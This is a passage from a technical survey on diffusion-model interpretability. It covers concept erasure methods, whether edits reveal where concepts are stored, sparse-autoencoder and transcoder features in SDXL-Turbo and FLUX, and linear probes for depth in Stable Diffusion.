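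DiffQuickFix edits a model in less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the fine-tuning methods Basu and colleagues compared it with, and it removed styles and objects about as well. When they changed the US president in the model from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' CLIP similarity to Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and their similarity to Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The method could also remove 50 artists' styles from one model.

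SDXL has no single site in its text encoders for such an edit, so in 2024 Basu and colleagues applied a similar formula to the cross-attention layers they had located with LocoGen, the method that sends a second prompt to a few adjacent layers. Their edit, LocoEdit, worked in SDXL and three versions of Stable Diffusion, though it weakened artists' styles less in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in the other two models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it matched DiffQuickFix on styles, did better on facts and did slightly worse on objects. It tended to change an object's distinctive features and leave the rest.

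Both methods had small side effects on 320 ordinary prompts. The unedited model's average CLIP score was 30.04, compared with 29.61 after DiffQuickFix removed a style and 29.99 after LocoEdit did. After edits to objects, the scores were 29.32 and 29.40, respectively.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tested DiffQuickFix on a harder set of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. After the edits, a classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 96.4% of pictures and the erased object in 94.0%. It still recognised the other styles in 93.9% of pictures and the other objects in 98.4%. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which applies a closed-form edit to the U-Net's cross-attention layers, erased its targets about as well, but the classifier recognised other styles in only 60.2% of pictures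 and other objects in 39.4%.

DiffQuickFix did worse with nudity, which Lee and colleagues describe as more abstract because it depends on posture and context as well as bare skin. The edit reduced the share of pictures with nudity on one test set from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP match between ordinary captions and their pictures fell from 0.310 to 0.273. That drop is proportionally far larger than the one Basu and colleagues measured after removing styles and objects. In FLUX.1-dev, the edit barely reduced nudity, from 4.49% to 4.44% of pictures on a similar test. FLUX has a second text encoder that DiffQuickFix does not edit, which probably explains much of the failure.

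Some later methods again explicitly protect other concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) penalizes changes to a layer's output on words from a large set of ordinary captions, much as *C* protected common keys in the 2020 method. The paper reports strong erasure in FLUX with little effect on other concepts.

### Whether an edit works where the concept is stored

A successful edit does not prove that the edited layer held the concept. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the success of an edit indicates where a fact is stored, using GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they used causal tracing to measure how much information about the fact each layer carried. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time.

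Tracing results, which are meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely predicted how well editing a layer would change that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

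ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left tracing little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, although plenty of variation remained.

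Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the running total. Editing identifies the layers where a change can alter the output, which may differ from the layers that tracing identifies as carrying the fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that comparing an edit at a chosen site with the same edit at random sites can mislead if the edit happens to suit the chosen site. In a language model with 1,024 attention heads, they studied 16 that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful than the same edit to random heads, which looked like good evidence that the 16 were special. But when the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did just as well. Of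 24 single heads chosen at random, five could each make the model as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did.

Image models offer a partial counterpart to these tests. In the text encoder, DiffQuickFix worked only at the layer identified by causal tracing. But the researchers averaged over concepts and tested only one simple edit. By Wang and Veitch's standard, the failures at later layers show only that this edit doesn't work there, so a trained edit might still work.

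The U-Net gives the opposite result, closer to that of Hase and colleagues. LocoEdit and UCE remove styles and objects by rewriting cross-attention layers, most of which had little effect in causal tracing. Someone choosing where to edit from the tracing results alone would have skipped those layers.

LocoEdit's success adds little to the evidence from LocoGen, because the two interventions are nearly the same. LocoEdit changes the weights of the layers LocoGen located so that a prompt naming Van Gogh produces the same keys and values as a prompt that doesn't name him. If LocoGen removes the style by temporarily swapping the prompts, this permanent change should remove it too.

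The exception is DeepFloyd, where LocoGen found layers that controlled the picture, but editing their weights produced unrelated images. Basu and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which spreads information about a subject over later words, while their formula rewrites only the subject's last token. An edit can fail even at a layer that matters because it changes the wrong part of the input.

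Lee and colleagues deliberately edited one layer and defined the concept at another. Their method changes weights only in the first block of the text encoder, but it chooses those changes by their effect on the output of the last block, where the encoder has combined the words into a complete meaning. This worked better overall than defining the concept at an early block, which erased the target more strongly but did more damage to other content.

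Limiting an edit to certain blocks can also be useful without any claim that those blocks store the concept. Zarei and colleagues taught diffusion transformers new subjects by fine-tuning only the blocks they had located, which worked better and caused less interference than fine-tuning the whole model. Part of the advantage could come from training fewer weights, and a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen blocks would measure how much.

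Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some training photographs almost exactly, and these also provide evidence against a single location. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) examines two methods that find and zero the weights thought to hold such a photograph. The methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same photograph, and both hid it without removing it from the model. A photograph is much more specific than a concept, so if even a photograph has no fixed location, a successful edit is weak evidence that the concept "tree" has one.

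### The concept or its usual trigger

If a model stops drawing trees in response to prompts that name them after one layer is edited, it may have lost the ability to draw trees, or only the link between the word and that ability. If only the link is gone, the edit identified that link, and the component that draws trees may be intact elsewhere in the model.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two outcomes of concept erasure, destruction and avoidance. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept under any conditions. In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the underlying knowledge remains. The researchers applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that models can often still produce supposedly erased concepts.

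UCE consistently behaved like avoidance, although with ordinary prompts a classifier recognised the erased concept in only 4.4% of its pictures, which by itself would suggest nearly complete removal. RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit several times, seemed thorough in some tests but not in others. Training the model directly to make the concept less likely came closer to destruction, but it also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in 52.2% of that model's pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

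The 75.0% score was the best of the seven methods, but UCE did badly at preserving other styles and objects in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The two evaluations used different images and sets of other concepts, so neither result measures how specific the edit is in general.

The images a model produces in place of the concept are a further clue to whether a method destroys the concept or avoids it. Methods closer to destruction tended to produce one substitute, while two fine-tuning methods closer to avoidance gave more varied results. Lu and colleagues suggest that after destruction the prompt still steers the model towards the missing concept, so it draws the nearest thing it can. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

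DiffQuickFix was not among the seven methods, but its design suggests avoidance because it leaves every weight in the U-Net unchanged. The same reasoning applies to some recent edits of FLUX, which lacks separate cross-attention layers, making the older formulas harder to apply. *GEM* (2026) describes UCE as fast and simple but limited by architecture. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gets around this limit by editing FLUX's embedding layers, leaving unchanged the attention blocks that had generated the concept. The edit suppressed cassette players within seconds and had minimal effect on nine other kinds of object.

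It is hard to tell from finished images alone whether an edited model has lost the ability to produce a concept or still has it but doesn't use it. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) therefore uses sparse autoencoders to examine the internal representations of edited models.

Some methods try to erase the visual content itself by adding reference pictures of the concept to the training, so that the edit no longer depends only on words. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), these methods risk suppressing unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target. Erasing through the word "tree" covers trees of every colour but may leave the model able to draw them. Using pictures of leafy trees may remove that ability, but it may also remove green awnings.

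*VisualErase* (2026) tries to isolate a concept, such as trees, by pairing each picture that contains it with a matching picture that does not. It then trains the model towards the picture without the concept, using both the original prompt and an empty one. Because the rest of the scene is the same in both pictures, this should reduce damage to things that merely appear near trees. However, the pairs cannot separate trees from their greenness unless some of the trees are bare.

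## Directions and sparse features inside diffusion layers

An edit to a model's weights can break the link between a word and its content without changing the part of the model that generates the content. Researchers can look for that part by keeping the weights fixed and shifting one layer's activations along a direction. *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) does this at the bottleneck of a U-Net, the low-resolution layer between its downsampling and upsampling halves.

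### A smile at the bottleneck

In a typical face model, the bottleneck has 512 units, each with 8 by 8 positions, the same size as the church GAN layer that contains the tree units. To find a direction for smiling, Kwon and colleagues turn a photograph into noise by running the sampler backwards, then regenerate it while a small network adds a shift Δ*h* to the bottleneck activations. They train this network until the image, as measured by CLIP, moves from "face" towards "smiling face". A penalty on changed pixels limits side effects, and the diffusion model's weights stay fixed.

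The sampler uses the predicted noise *ε* twice at every step, and the method shifts only one of the two uses:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

$$P_t(\epsilon) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t(\epsilon) = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

*P<sub>t</sub>* estimates the finished picture, and *D<sub>t</sub>* puts some of the noise back. *α<sub>t</sub>* rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. If it goes from 0.45 to 0.50 in one step, and the shift changes the predicted noise by *δ*, the *P<sub>t</sub>* term changes by −0.78*δ*. If the *D<sub>t</sub>* term also used the shifted prediction, it would change by +0.71*δ*, leaving a net change of −0.07*δ*. Shifting only the *P<sub>t</sub>* term therefore makes the effect of this step about ten times as large. *Discovering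 Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that shifting only this term amplifies edits but is not essential. Shifting both terms also works, and it needs one pass through the network per step instead of two.

Kwon and colleagues report four properties of this space. The same shift has the same effect on different pictures. Scaling a shift changes the strength of its effect, and adding two shifts combines their effects. Small random shifts leave the picture realistic. The shifts are also consistent across denoising steps, so one averaged shift can replace the separate shifts for each step. They also report that the method worked with three designs of diffusion model and on pictures of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

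A direction that transfers between pictures meets part of the generality condition. Cropped portraits are an easy case, though, because the shift has separate values for each position and the mouth is always in about the same place. Specificity is weaker. When *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scaled one of these smile directions up and down, the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed.

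The bottleneck also holds only part of the information about the image, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out. Its activations vary with the denoising step and the random seed as well as the prompt, according to *Decoding Diffusion* (2024).

### Learning a dictionary of features

Kwon and colleagues had to name a concept before they could look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder searches without names. It encodes a layer's activations *h* as a long list of strengths *z*, then rebuilds them from a dictionary of directions *f<sub>i</sub>*:

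$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes every active entry, so that a few entries should be enough for each input.

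The two-unit layer from the earlier example represents trees as (1, 0), doors as (−0.5, 0.87) and people as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A door of strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.73). Both units also respond to people, so neither alone identifies a door. The dot products of the activations with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the door entry, and multiplying the door direction by 2 rebuilds the activations exactly. If *λ* is 0.1, the loss is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

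A dictionary with one entry for each unit and sign could also rebuild the activations exactly, but it would need strengths of 1 and 1.73, giving a loss of 0.27. Training therefore favours the direction for doors, which a search through single units would miss.

The same arithmetic explains why the result depends on dictionary size. If a tree and a door appear together, each at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The penalty is 0.20 with separate entries for tree and door, but 0.10 with a fourth entry pointing in that direction. If trees often stand beside doors, a larger dictionary may therefore learn a feature for "tree beside a door", even if the generator handles the two separately.

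Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's entries are parts that the generator itself uses. When He and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for a face model from 16 to 512 entries per unit, the reconstruction error fell from 0.093 to 0.006 and the share of entries in regular use fell from 6.3% to 0.4%, but neither number measures whether the generator uses those entries. Separate training runs can also find different directions, as Shi and colleagues describe for other networks. A researcher who finds a "tree" feature should therefore retrain the dictionary with another seed and another size, and check that the feature reappears.

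### Four blocks of SDXL-Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step. They chose the four blocks with the largest effect on the image from the 11 that take the prompt as input. For each block, they recorded the difference between its output and its input, so the features describe what the block adds. Images from 1.5 million prompts, with 16 by 16 positions each, gave 384 million training examples per block.

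Their best dictionaries have 5,120 entries for 1,280 units. They keep the 160 largest strengths at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising strengths.

The researchers built a program that lets users paint a feature onto part of a picture as the model generates it. They used this program and the pictures in which features were most active to propose a role for each block, then checked those roles with a benchmark.

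| Block | Place in the U-Net | Proposed role | Use in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | shrinking half | composition | rarely selected |
| mid.0 | bottleneck | unclear, perhaps abstract content | little effect |
| up.0.0 | enlarging half | objects and local detail | most selected for adding, deleting or changing objects, and for changing content or pose |
| up.0.1 | enlarging half, next block | colour, texture and style | most selected for changing colour, material, background or style |

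The benchmark runs the model twice from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmentation network marks the two animals. For each feature *ρ*, the researchers average its strength *s<sub>ρ</sub>* inside each animal's area and compute

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}}$$

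This ranks the features by how much they distinguish the bunny from the pig. The researchers subtract some of the pig's features from the pig run, add some of the bunny's, and let the model finish the image. They score the result by its CLIP similarity to the bunny prompt and its perceptual distance from the original picture. A good edit increases the similarity with little increase in the distance.

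Across 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, sparse features gave a better trade-off than the blocks' own units in every category except deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object moved to another spot. Sparse features also did better than copying the whole block's activations within the marked area, again except for deletion, although Surkov and colleagues call this simple copying method highly effective.

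The dictionary's main benefit is therefore finer control. The evidence that a given feature has one meaning is weaker, because many of the edits changed dozens of features at once. The CLIP score is also limited, since a pig with a rabbit's fur might score well. The separation between the two blocks in the enlarging half is better supported, because it appeared both in the painting program and in the benchmark, where the ranking did not depend on anyone's idea of what a block does.

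The benchmark and the program give different results for the composition block, which Surkov and colleagues found surprising. A likely reason for the difference is that two runs from the same noise with nearly the same prompt share a layout, so layout features barely differ between them and rank low.

Although trained in a different setting, the dictionaries also rebuilt activations well in SDXL-Turbo's four-step mode and in the 20-step process of SDXL, the model from which SDXL-Turbo derives. For FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion transformer, the researchers trained a new dictionary and gave examples of successful edits.

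### When a feature can change the picture

A single-step model can't show how features develop during denoising. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, therefore studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps. They trained separate dictionaries for the first, middle and last steps, at the bottleneck and one block on each side of it.

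Tinaz and colleagues also changed how features are named. In a common method, a language model summarises the captions of the pictures that activate a feature most strongly. They object that these summaries carry over the language model's errors, and that Surkov and colleagues used only a few dozen images per feature. They instead generate 40,000 pictures, find the objects in them with detection and segmentation networks, and name a feature after an object only if the feature's active area and the object's area overlap by more than 0.5, ten times the threshold in *GAN Dissection*. This method doesn't rely on a feature's few strongest examples, but it still can't separate trees from greenness in pictures where the two coincide.

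The researchers used these names to predict where objects would appear in 5,000 new pictures. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture shows nothing recognisable, the overlap between predicted and actual areas was already about 0.26 at the bottleneck. It rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off. In one picture of a church, features at the middle step marked the whole building, while those at the last step left out the doors and windows, which by then seemed to have their own features.

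Tinaz and colleagues could read layout from all three blocks, so they saw no strong specialisation for it. This is consistent with the composition block in SDXL-Turbo, since many layers may carry layout information even if editing one of them changes the layout more than editing the others.

The researchers tested whether they could control the image by changing features at the bottleneck. One edit was meant to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and another applied a style to the whole picture.

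| Stage of denoising | Moving an object | Applying a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | works | changes the composition, without the style |
| Middle | fails and distorts the picture | works, and keeps the composition |
| Final | changes small details | changes fine texture |

Pushing the book feature in the middle stage left the large book in place and turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book. The feature could apparently still determine what an object was when it could no longer change the layout. This is a single example, but turning a cup into a book is hard to explain as a change in surface appearance.

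One of the style features was most active on beach pictures with both sea and sand. In the middle stage, the style edits produced effects such as a cartoon look and a sandy texture. If the sandy texture came from the beach feature, then the pictures that activated the feature most suggested a place, but its effect at that stage was closer to a material.

The early failure of the style edits is harder to interpret. Each stage has its own dictionary, and the researchers chose the style features from the middle one, then looked for features with similar names in the others, so an early "cartoon" feature may be a poor match. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues also switched prompts during the run and found that a style usually has to enter early. A prompt acts on the whole network for all the remaining steps,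 so the two experiments may measure different things.

The early edits had to be strong. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that they had to overpower the original layout, which skip connections carried around the bottleneck and which the model's second pass at each step, run without the prompt, also carried. Samplers use this second pass to strengthen the prompt's effect. Like ablation, such strong edits may take the activations outside their normal range.

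### Fitting features to named concepts

CASL (He and colleagues, January 2026) combines a dictionary learned without labels with labelled concepts. It first trains a sparse autoencoder at the bottleneck of a face model, with 65,536 entries for 512 units. It then learns a linear map from the entries' strengths to a shift that adds a named concept, using the same kind of CLIP loss as Kwon and colleagues. For each concept, it keeps the entry with the largest weight in the map and edits through that entry alone.

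They score specificity and strength together, as the editing precision ratio:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute's score}}{\text{average change in the other attributes' scores}}$$

The scores come from a classifier trained on about 40 facial attributes. A ratio of 1 means the edit changed the target no more than a typical other attribute. On 32 faces per attribute, CASL scored 4.47 for smiling, 2.16 for beards, 1.82 for youth, 1.39 for blond hair and 1.06 for a big nose. It beat five other editing methods on all five attributes, but its margin for noses was tiny, and a ratio so close to 1 is weak evidence that the edit was specific.

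The ranking also depends on the classifier. He and colleagues repeated the measurement with three other classifiers and recommend comparing scores only when they come from the same classifier. For smiling, the leading methods scored as follows.

| Classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit | Kwon and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 | 3.49 |
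| VGG-16 | 3.63 | 4.68 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

With VGG-16, CASL led the other editing methods on two of the five attributes, and with ViT-B/16 on one.

A more basic doubt is that CASL may impose a concept rather than find one. The edit follows a direction that the researchers trained to produce a smile, not the dictionary's own direction for the chosen entry. The entry's strength only sets how far to go at each position, so a successful edit could come almost entirely from the trained direction.

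A separate test is consistent with this. A simple classifier using only the top entry for smiling separated smiling from unsmiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. With 16 entries, it reached 99.3% for smiling and 81.8% for big noses. Information about smiles is therefore concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, but no single entry comes close to representing "smile". Wang and Veitch's work on language models suggests a useful control, which is training the same kind of map through randomly chosen entries and checking whether the edits are any worse.

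When CASL changes one entry, the ratio of target change to side effects stays nearly constant as the push gets stronger. With several entries, the ratio for smiling falls, which suggests that each additional entry brings in other content.

### Pictures that excite a feature

Feature visualisation constructs an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible, so it needs no captions or labels. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026) applies it to one layer in the upsampling half of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compares sparse features with the layer's raw units.

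The method starts from a picture and, in some runs, adds the amount of noise normally present at the chosen step. It then measures the feature's activation, adjusts the picture's compressed form to raise that activation, and repeats this 100 times. Because a feature may matter only at certain steps, the researchers use up to three steps at which it is most often among the 20 most active features.

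Raw units gave mixed results. The visualisation of one unit showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the training images that activated it most strongly were of dogs, cats and bears. The unit could represent animals in general or just animal surfaces, and the visualisation doesn't show which.

Several sparse features gave clearer pictures. One produced human figures at two of its three steps, and others produced roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. The most informative feature responds to how an image is arranged, and it produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its strongest examples had no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal composition was obvious only from the visualisation. A label based on what those examples depicted would have missed it.

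The feature correlates strongly with diagonals, but the evidence that it causes them is weak. Pushing the feature during generation produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal. The push may have been too large, because the chosen setting was, by the formula in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, 500 times the feature's highest activation on the training data.

The visualisations also push features beyond their normal range. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. An input this extreme may show an exaggerated version of what normally triggers the feature, or something that excites it by accident. The visualisations of sparse features mostly agreed with ordinary examples, which makes an accident less likely.

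The results also depend on the settings. Every attempt that didn't start from a picture made by pushing the same feature collapsed into noise. The image for one feature looked like a muddy crowd until stronger constraints turned it into cables, which matched the feature's examples. The researchers tuned the constraints by eye, so they may have favoured settings that produced nameable things. They also judged the final comparison by eye, using a few selected features from one layer.

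### Circuits between features

Researchers can also check a feature's label against the features that activate it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced these connections between features in FLUX.1-schnell, which generates an image in four steps. It used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore describes what the sublayer computes as well as what it represents. The study trained 32 transcoders, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of the first 16 blocks.

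For one picture, they freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors at their actual values. The input to a chosen feature then becomes a sum, apart from a constant:

$$h^* = b^* + \sum_i z_i\, w_{i \to *} + \text{errors} + \text{inputs}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of an earlier feature and *w<sub>i→∗</sub>* measures how strongly its direction feeds the chosen one. The earlier feature supports the chosen one if the product of these values is positive and suppresses it if the product is negative. Repeating the calculation for the most important sources gives a graph. These graphs are partial accounts. For image features, earlier features explain only 46% of the sum in a typical pruned graph, while errors account for 30%.

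Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to choose edits, and in ten experiments annotators judged the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them. In the graph for a baseball bat, some features fire on the words "baseball bat" and others on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the "baseball bat" features replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of pictures. Suppressing the related-word features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat, typically a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of pictures. The model thus seems to represent the bat's shape partly separately from its associations.

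The colour example is closer to the dispute about the church generator's trees. FLUX has a feature that is active on red regions, whatever the object. On the prompt "a white stop sign", features tied to "stop sign" activate it more strongly than the word "white" suppresses it, so the sign comes out red. The researchers suppressed this feature on eight prompts of this kind, either alone or with three other features, and generated 240 images for each condition.

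| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three that are most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
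| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The red feature alone changed the colour of some objects and destroyed none, so it is a good candidate for a component that controls colour separately from the object. Adding three features from the graph changed the colour more often but destroyed some objects. The main advantage of the graph's features over features that are often active together was that they destroyed fewer objects; their advantage in changing colour was not statistically significant. With a blue strawberry, the graph's features destroyed the fruit in all 30 pictures. Mazur and colleagues suggest that redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. Green may play a similar role for some trees, in which case "tree" and "green" would be partly entangled in the model itself.

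The researchers also found two features for reflections, in adjacent layers. Both are active on the reflection of an object in water or a mirror. The later one is not active on the object itself, so it can't depend only on the object's appearance. When suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened the reflection, the surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 pictures, compared with 18 of 48 for the later feature. The earlier feature is therefore more specific, although suppressing it tends to leave a blur where the reflection was.

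These edits are far outside the normal range. A transcoder feature's strength is never negative, but the colour experiment multiplied it by −80 and the reflection experiment by −30. As a control, the reflection experiment also suppressed, at the same strength, two features from the same layer that the graph ranked as unimportant. All 85 pictures stayed unchanged, so an edit of that size does not by itself damage the picture, at least for those features.

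As in Stable Diffusion, the effect of an edit depends on when it is made. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. The share of influence from text in the graphs also fell, from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

The researchers chose these examples after looking through about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose them before knowing whether the edit would work, which limits the bias, but the success rates still apply to promising cases and not to features in general.

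### Answers in ordinary language

Researchers have to work out what each dictionary entry means. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about the image they will produce. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 image positions into 64 tokens and inserts them into the language model. Training used 500,000 sets of activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with about five questions for each.

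Half of the test questions were about things in the prompt, and the rest were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt asked only for "capital letter a". The reader model answered from activations at step 6, 13 or 21 of 28. At every step, it did better than a slightly larger vision-language model given the unfinished picture. It answered poorly when given no activations or those of another picture, so it was not simply guessing what pictures usually contain.

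Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already readable at step 6, and accuracy for them improved little afterwards. Texture, colour, clothing and the exact identity of objects became much easier to read at later steps. This order agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found in a different model. Yamamoto and colleagues note that low accuracy is ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the readout method may have failed to extract it.

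A trained reader may also compute something that the generator never computes, which is the usual objection to reading classifiers. Yamamoto and colleagues responded with two interventions. They first trained small changes to the generator's weights until the reader gave a desired answer, such as "pencil" for the medium of the picture. With changes to the picture kept below a fixed limit, this produced the desired attribute in 40.6% of pictures, compared with 16.4% for training through the vision-language model and 16.8% for an established method called Concept Sliders. The result shows that the reader tracks something that affects the picture, but the training could have created a new way for the generator to produce "pencil" instead of using an existing one.

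The second intervention used only activations the model had produced itself. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They used the reader's answers to rank 1,375 components of the model (attention heads, their biases and the sublayers that process each position) by estimated influence on that attribute. They then copied the top components' outputs from one run into the other at every step.

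| Components copied | Chosen at random | Chosen with the vision-language model | Chosen with the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

The percentages are the share of pictures that took on the other picture's attribute, averaged over five attributes. A small fraction of the model can therefore account for the difference between two doors. But the highest-ranked components, especially one in the first block, were much the same for every attribute, so they seem to be used for drawing in general. The more specific components rank lower. Another AI model judged the pictures and checked only the attribute in question, not whether a door kept its shape, its handle and its place in the wall when its colour changed.

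## Whether internal features carry scene structure or only surface appearance

Turning a red door blue in a picture should not change its shape or its place in the wall, but moving the door should also move its shadow. Whether an edit inside a generator preserves these relationships depends on what the generator's layers represent.

One hypothesis is that the layers model which objects are in a scene, how far away they are, and where the light comes from. The other is that they model correlations among image patches. For example, leaves usually border other leaves, sky lies above roofs, and a dark patch often touches the foot of a wall. A model that learned enough of these correlations could generate images that look like views of a scene without representing the scene.

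The hypotheses predict different results from editing an internal feature. If a layer has a variable for an object's position, changing it should move the whole object, uncover the background behind it, and shift its shadow and reflection. If the layer holds only local appearance, the edit should change the edited patches and blend the neighbouring ones with them, but there is no reason to expect a distant reflection to change.

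The difference between scene structure and surface appearance is partly a matter of degree. Attention connects every patch to every other, and a model that captured all the correlations in photographs would also draw correct shadows. It is more useful to ask whether a few internal quantities consistently control many distant pixels, as depth and light do in a real scene.

### Reading depth and foreground from Stable Diffusion

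In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for two kinds of scene structure in the internal features of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth data. One was the relative depth of each part of the picture, and the other was the division between the background and the salient object (whatever stands out most to a viewer).

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each, and discarded unsuitable ones such as distorted scenes and flat comic art. They used 246 of the remaining 617 for training and 371 for testing. A generated picture has no true depth to measure, so they used two existing networks to produce the labels, MiDaS to estimate depth and TRACER to outline the salient object.

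The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple models that read a property off a layer's activations. The depth probe for layer *l* at step *t* is

$$\hat{d} = \text{Interp}(W h_{l,t})$$

Here *h<sub>l,t</sub>* stands for the activations, and Interp enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The weights *W* are the same at every position, so the probe succeeds only if one direction represents depth everywhere. The object probe works the same way but chooses between two labels. Its score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and labelled objects share, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

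The probes read self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information. At the last step, probes on the layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net averaged a Dice score of 0.85 and a depth error of 0.47. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights reached 0.30 and 0.95 at best, so the accuracy depended partly on what the model had learned. Convolutional layers gave weaker results, perhaps because their filters are too small to span distant parts of the image.

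A second control used the autoencoder that converts between latents and pixels. If the latent already contained depth in a simple form, depth should be detectable in the autoencoder's activations.

| Activations | Object score, step 5 | Object score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

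Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the picture until step 11. The model therefore seems to form a rough layout before it draws the surfaces from which another network could infer depth. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because MiDaS was not built for noisy pictures.

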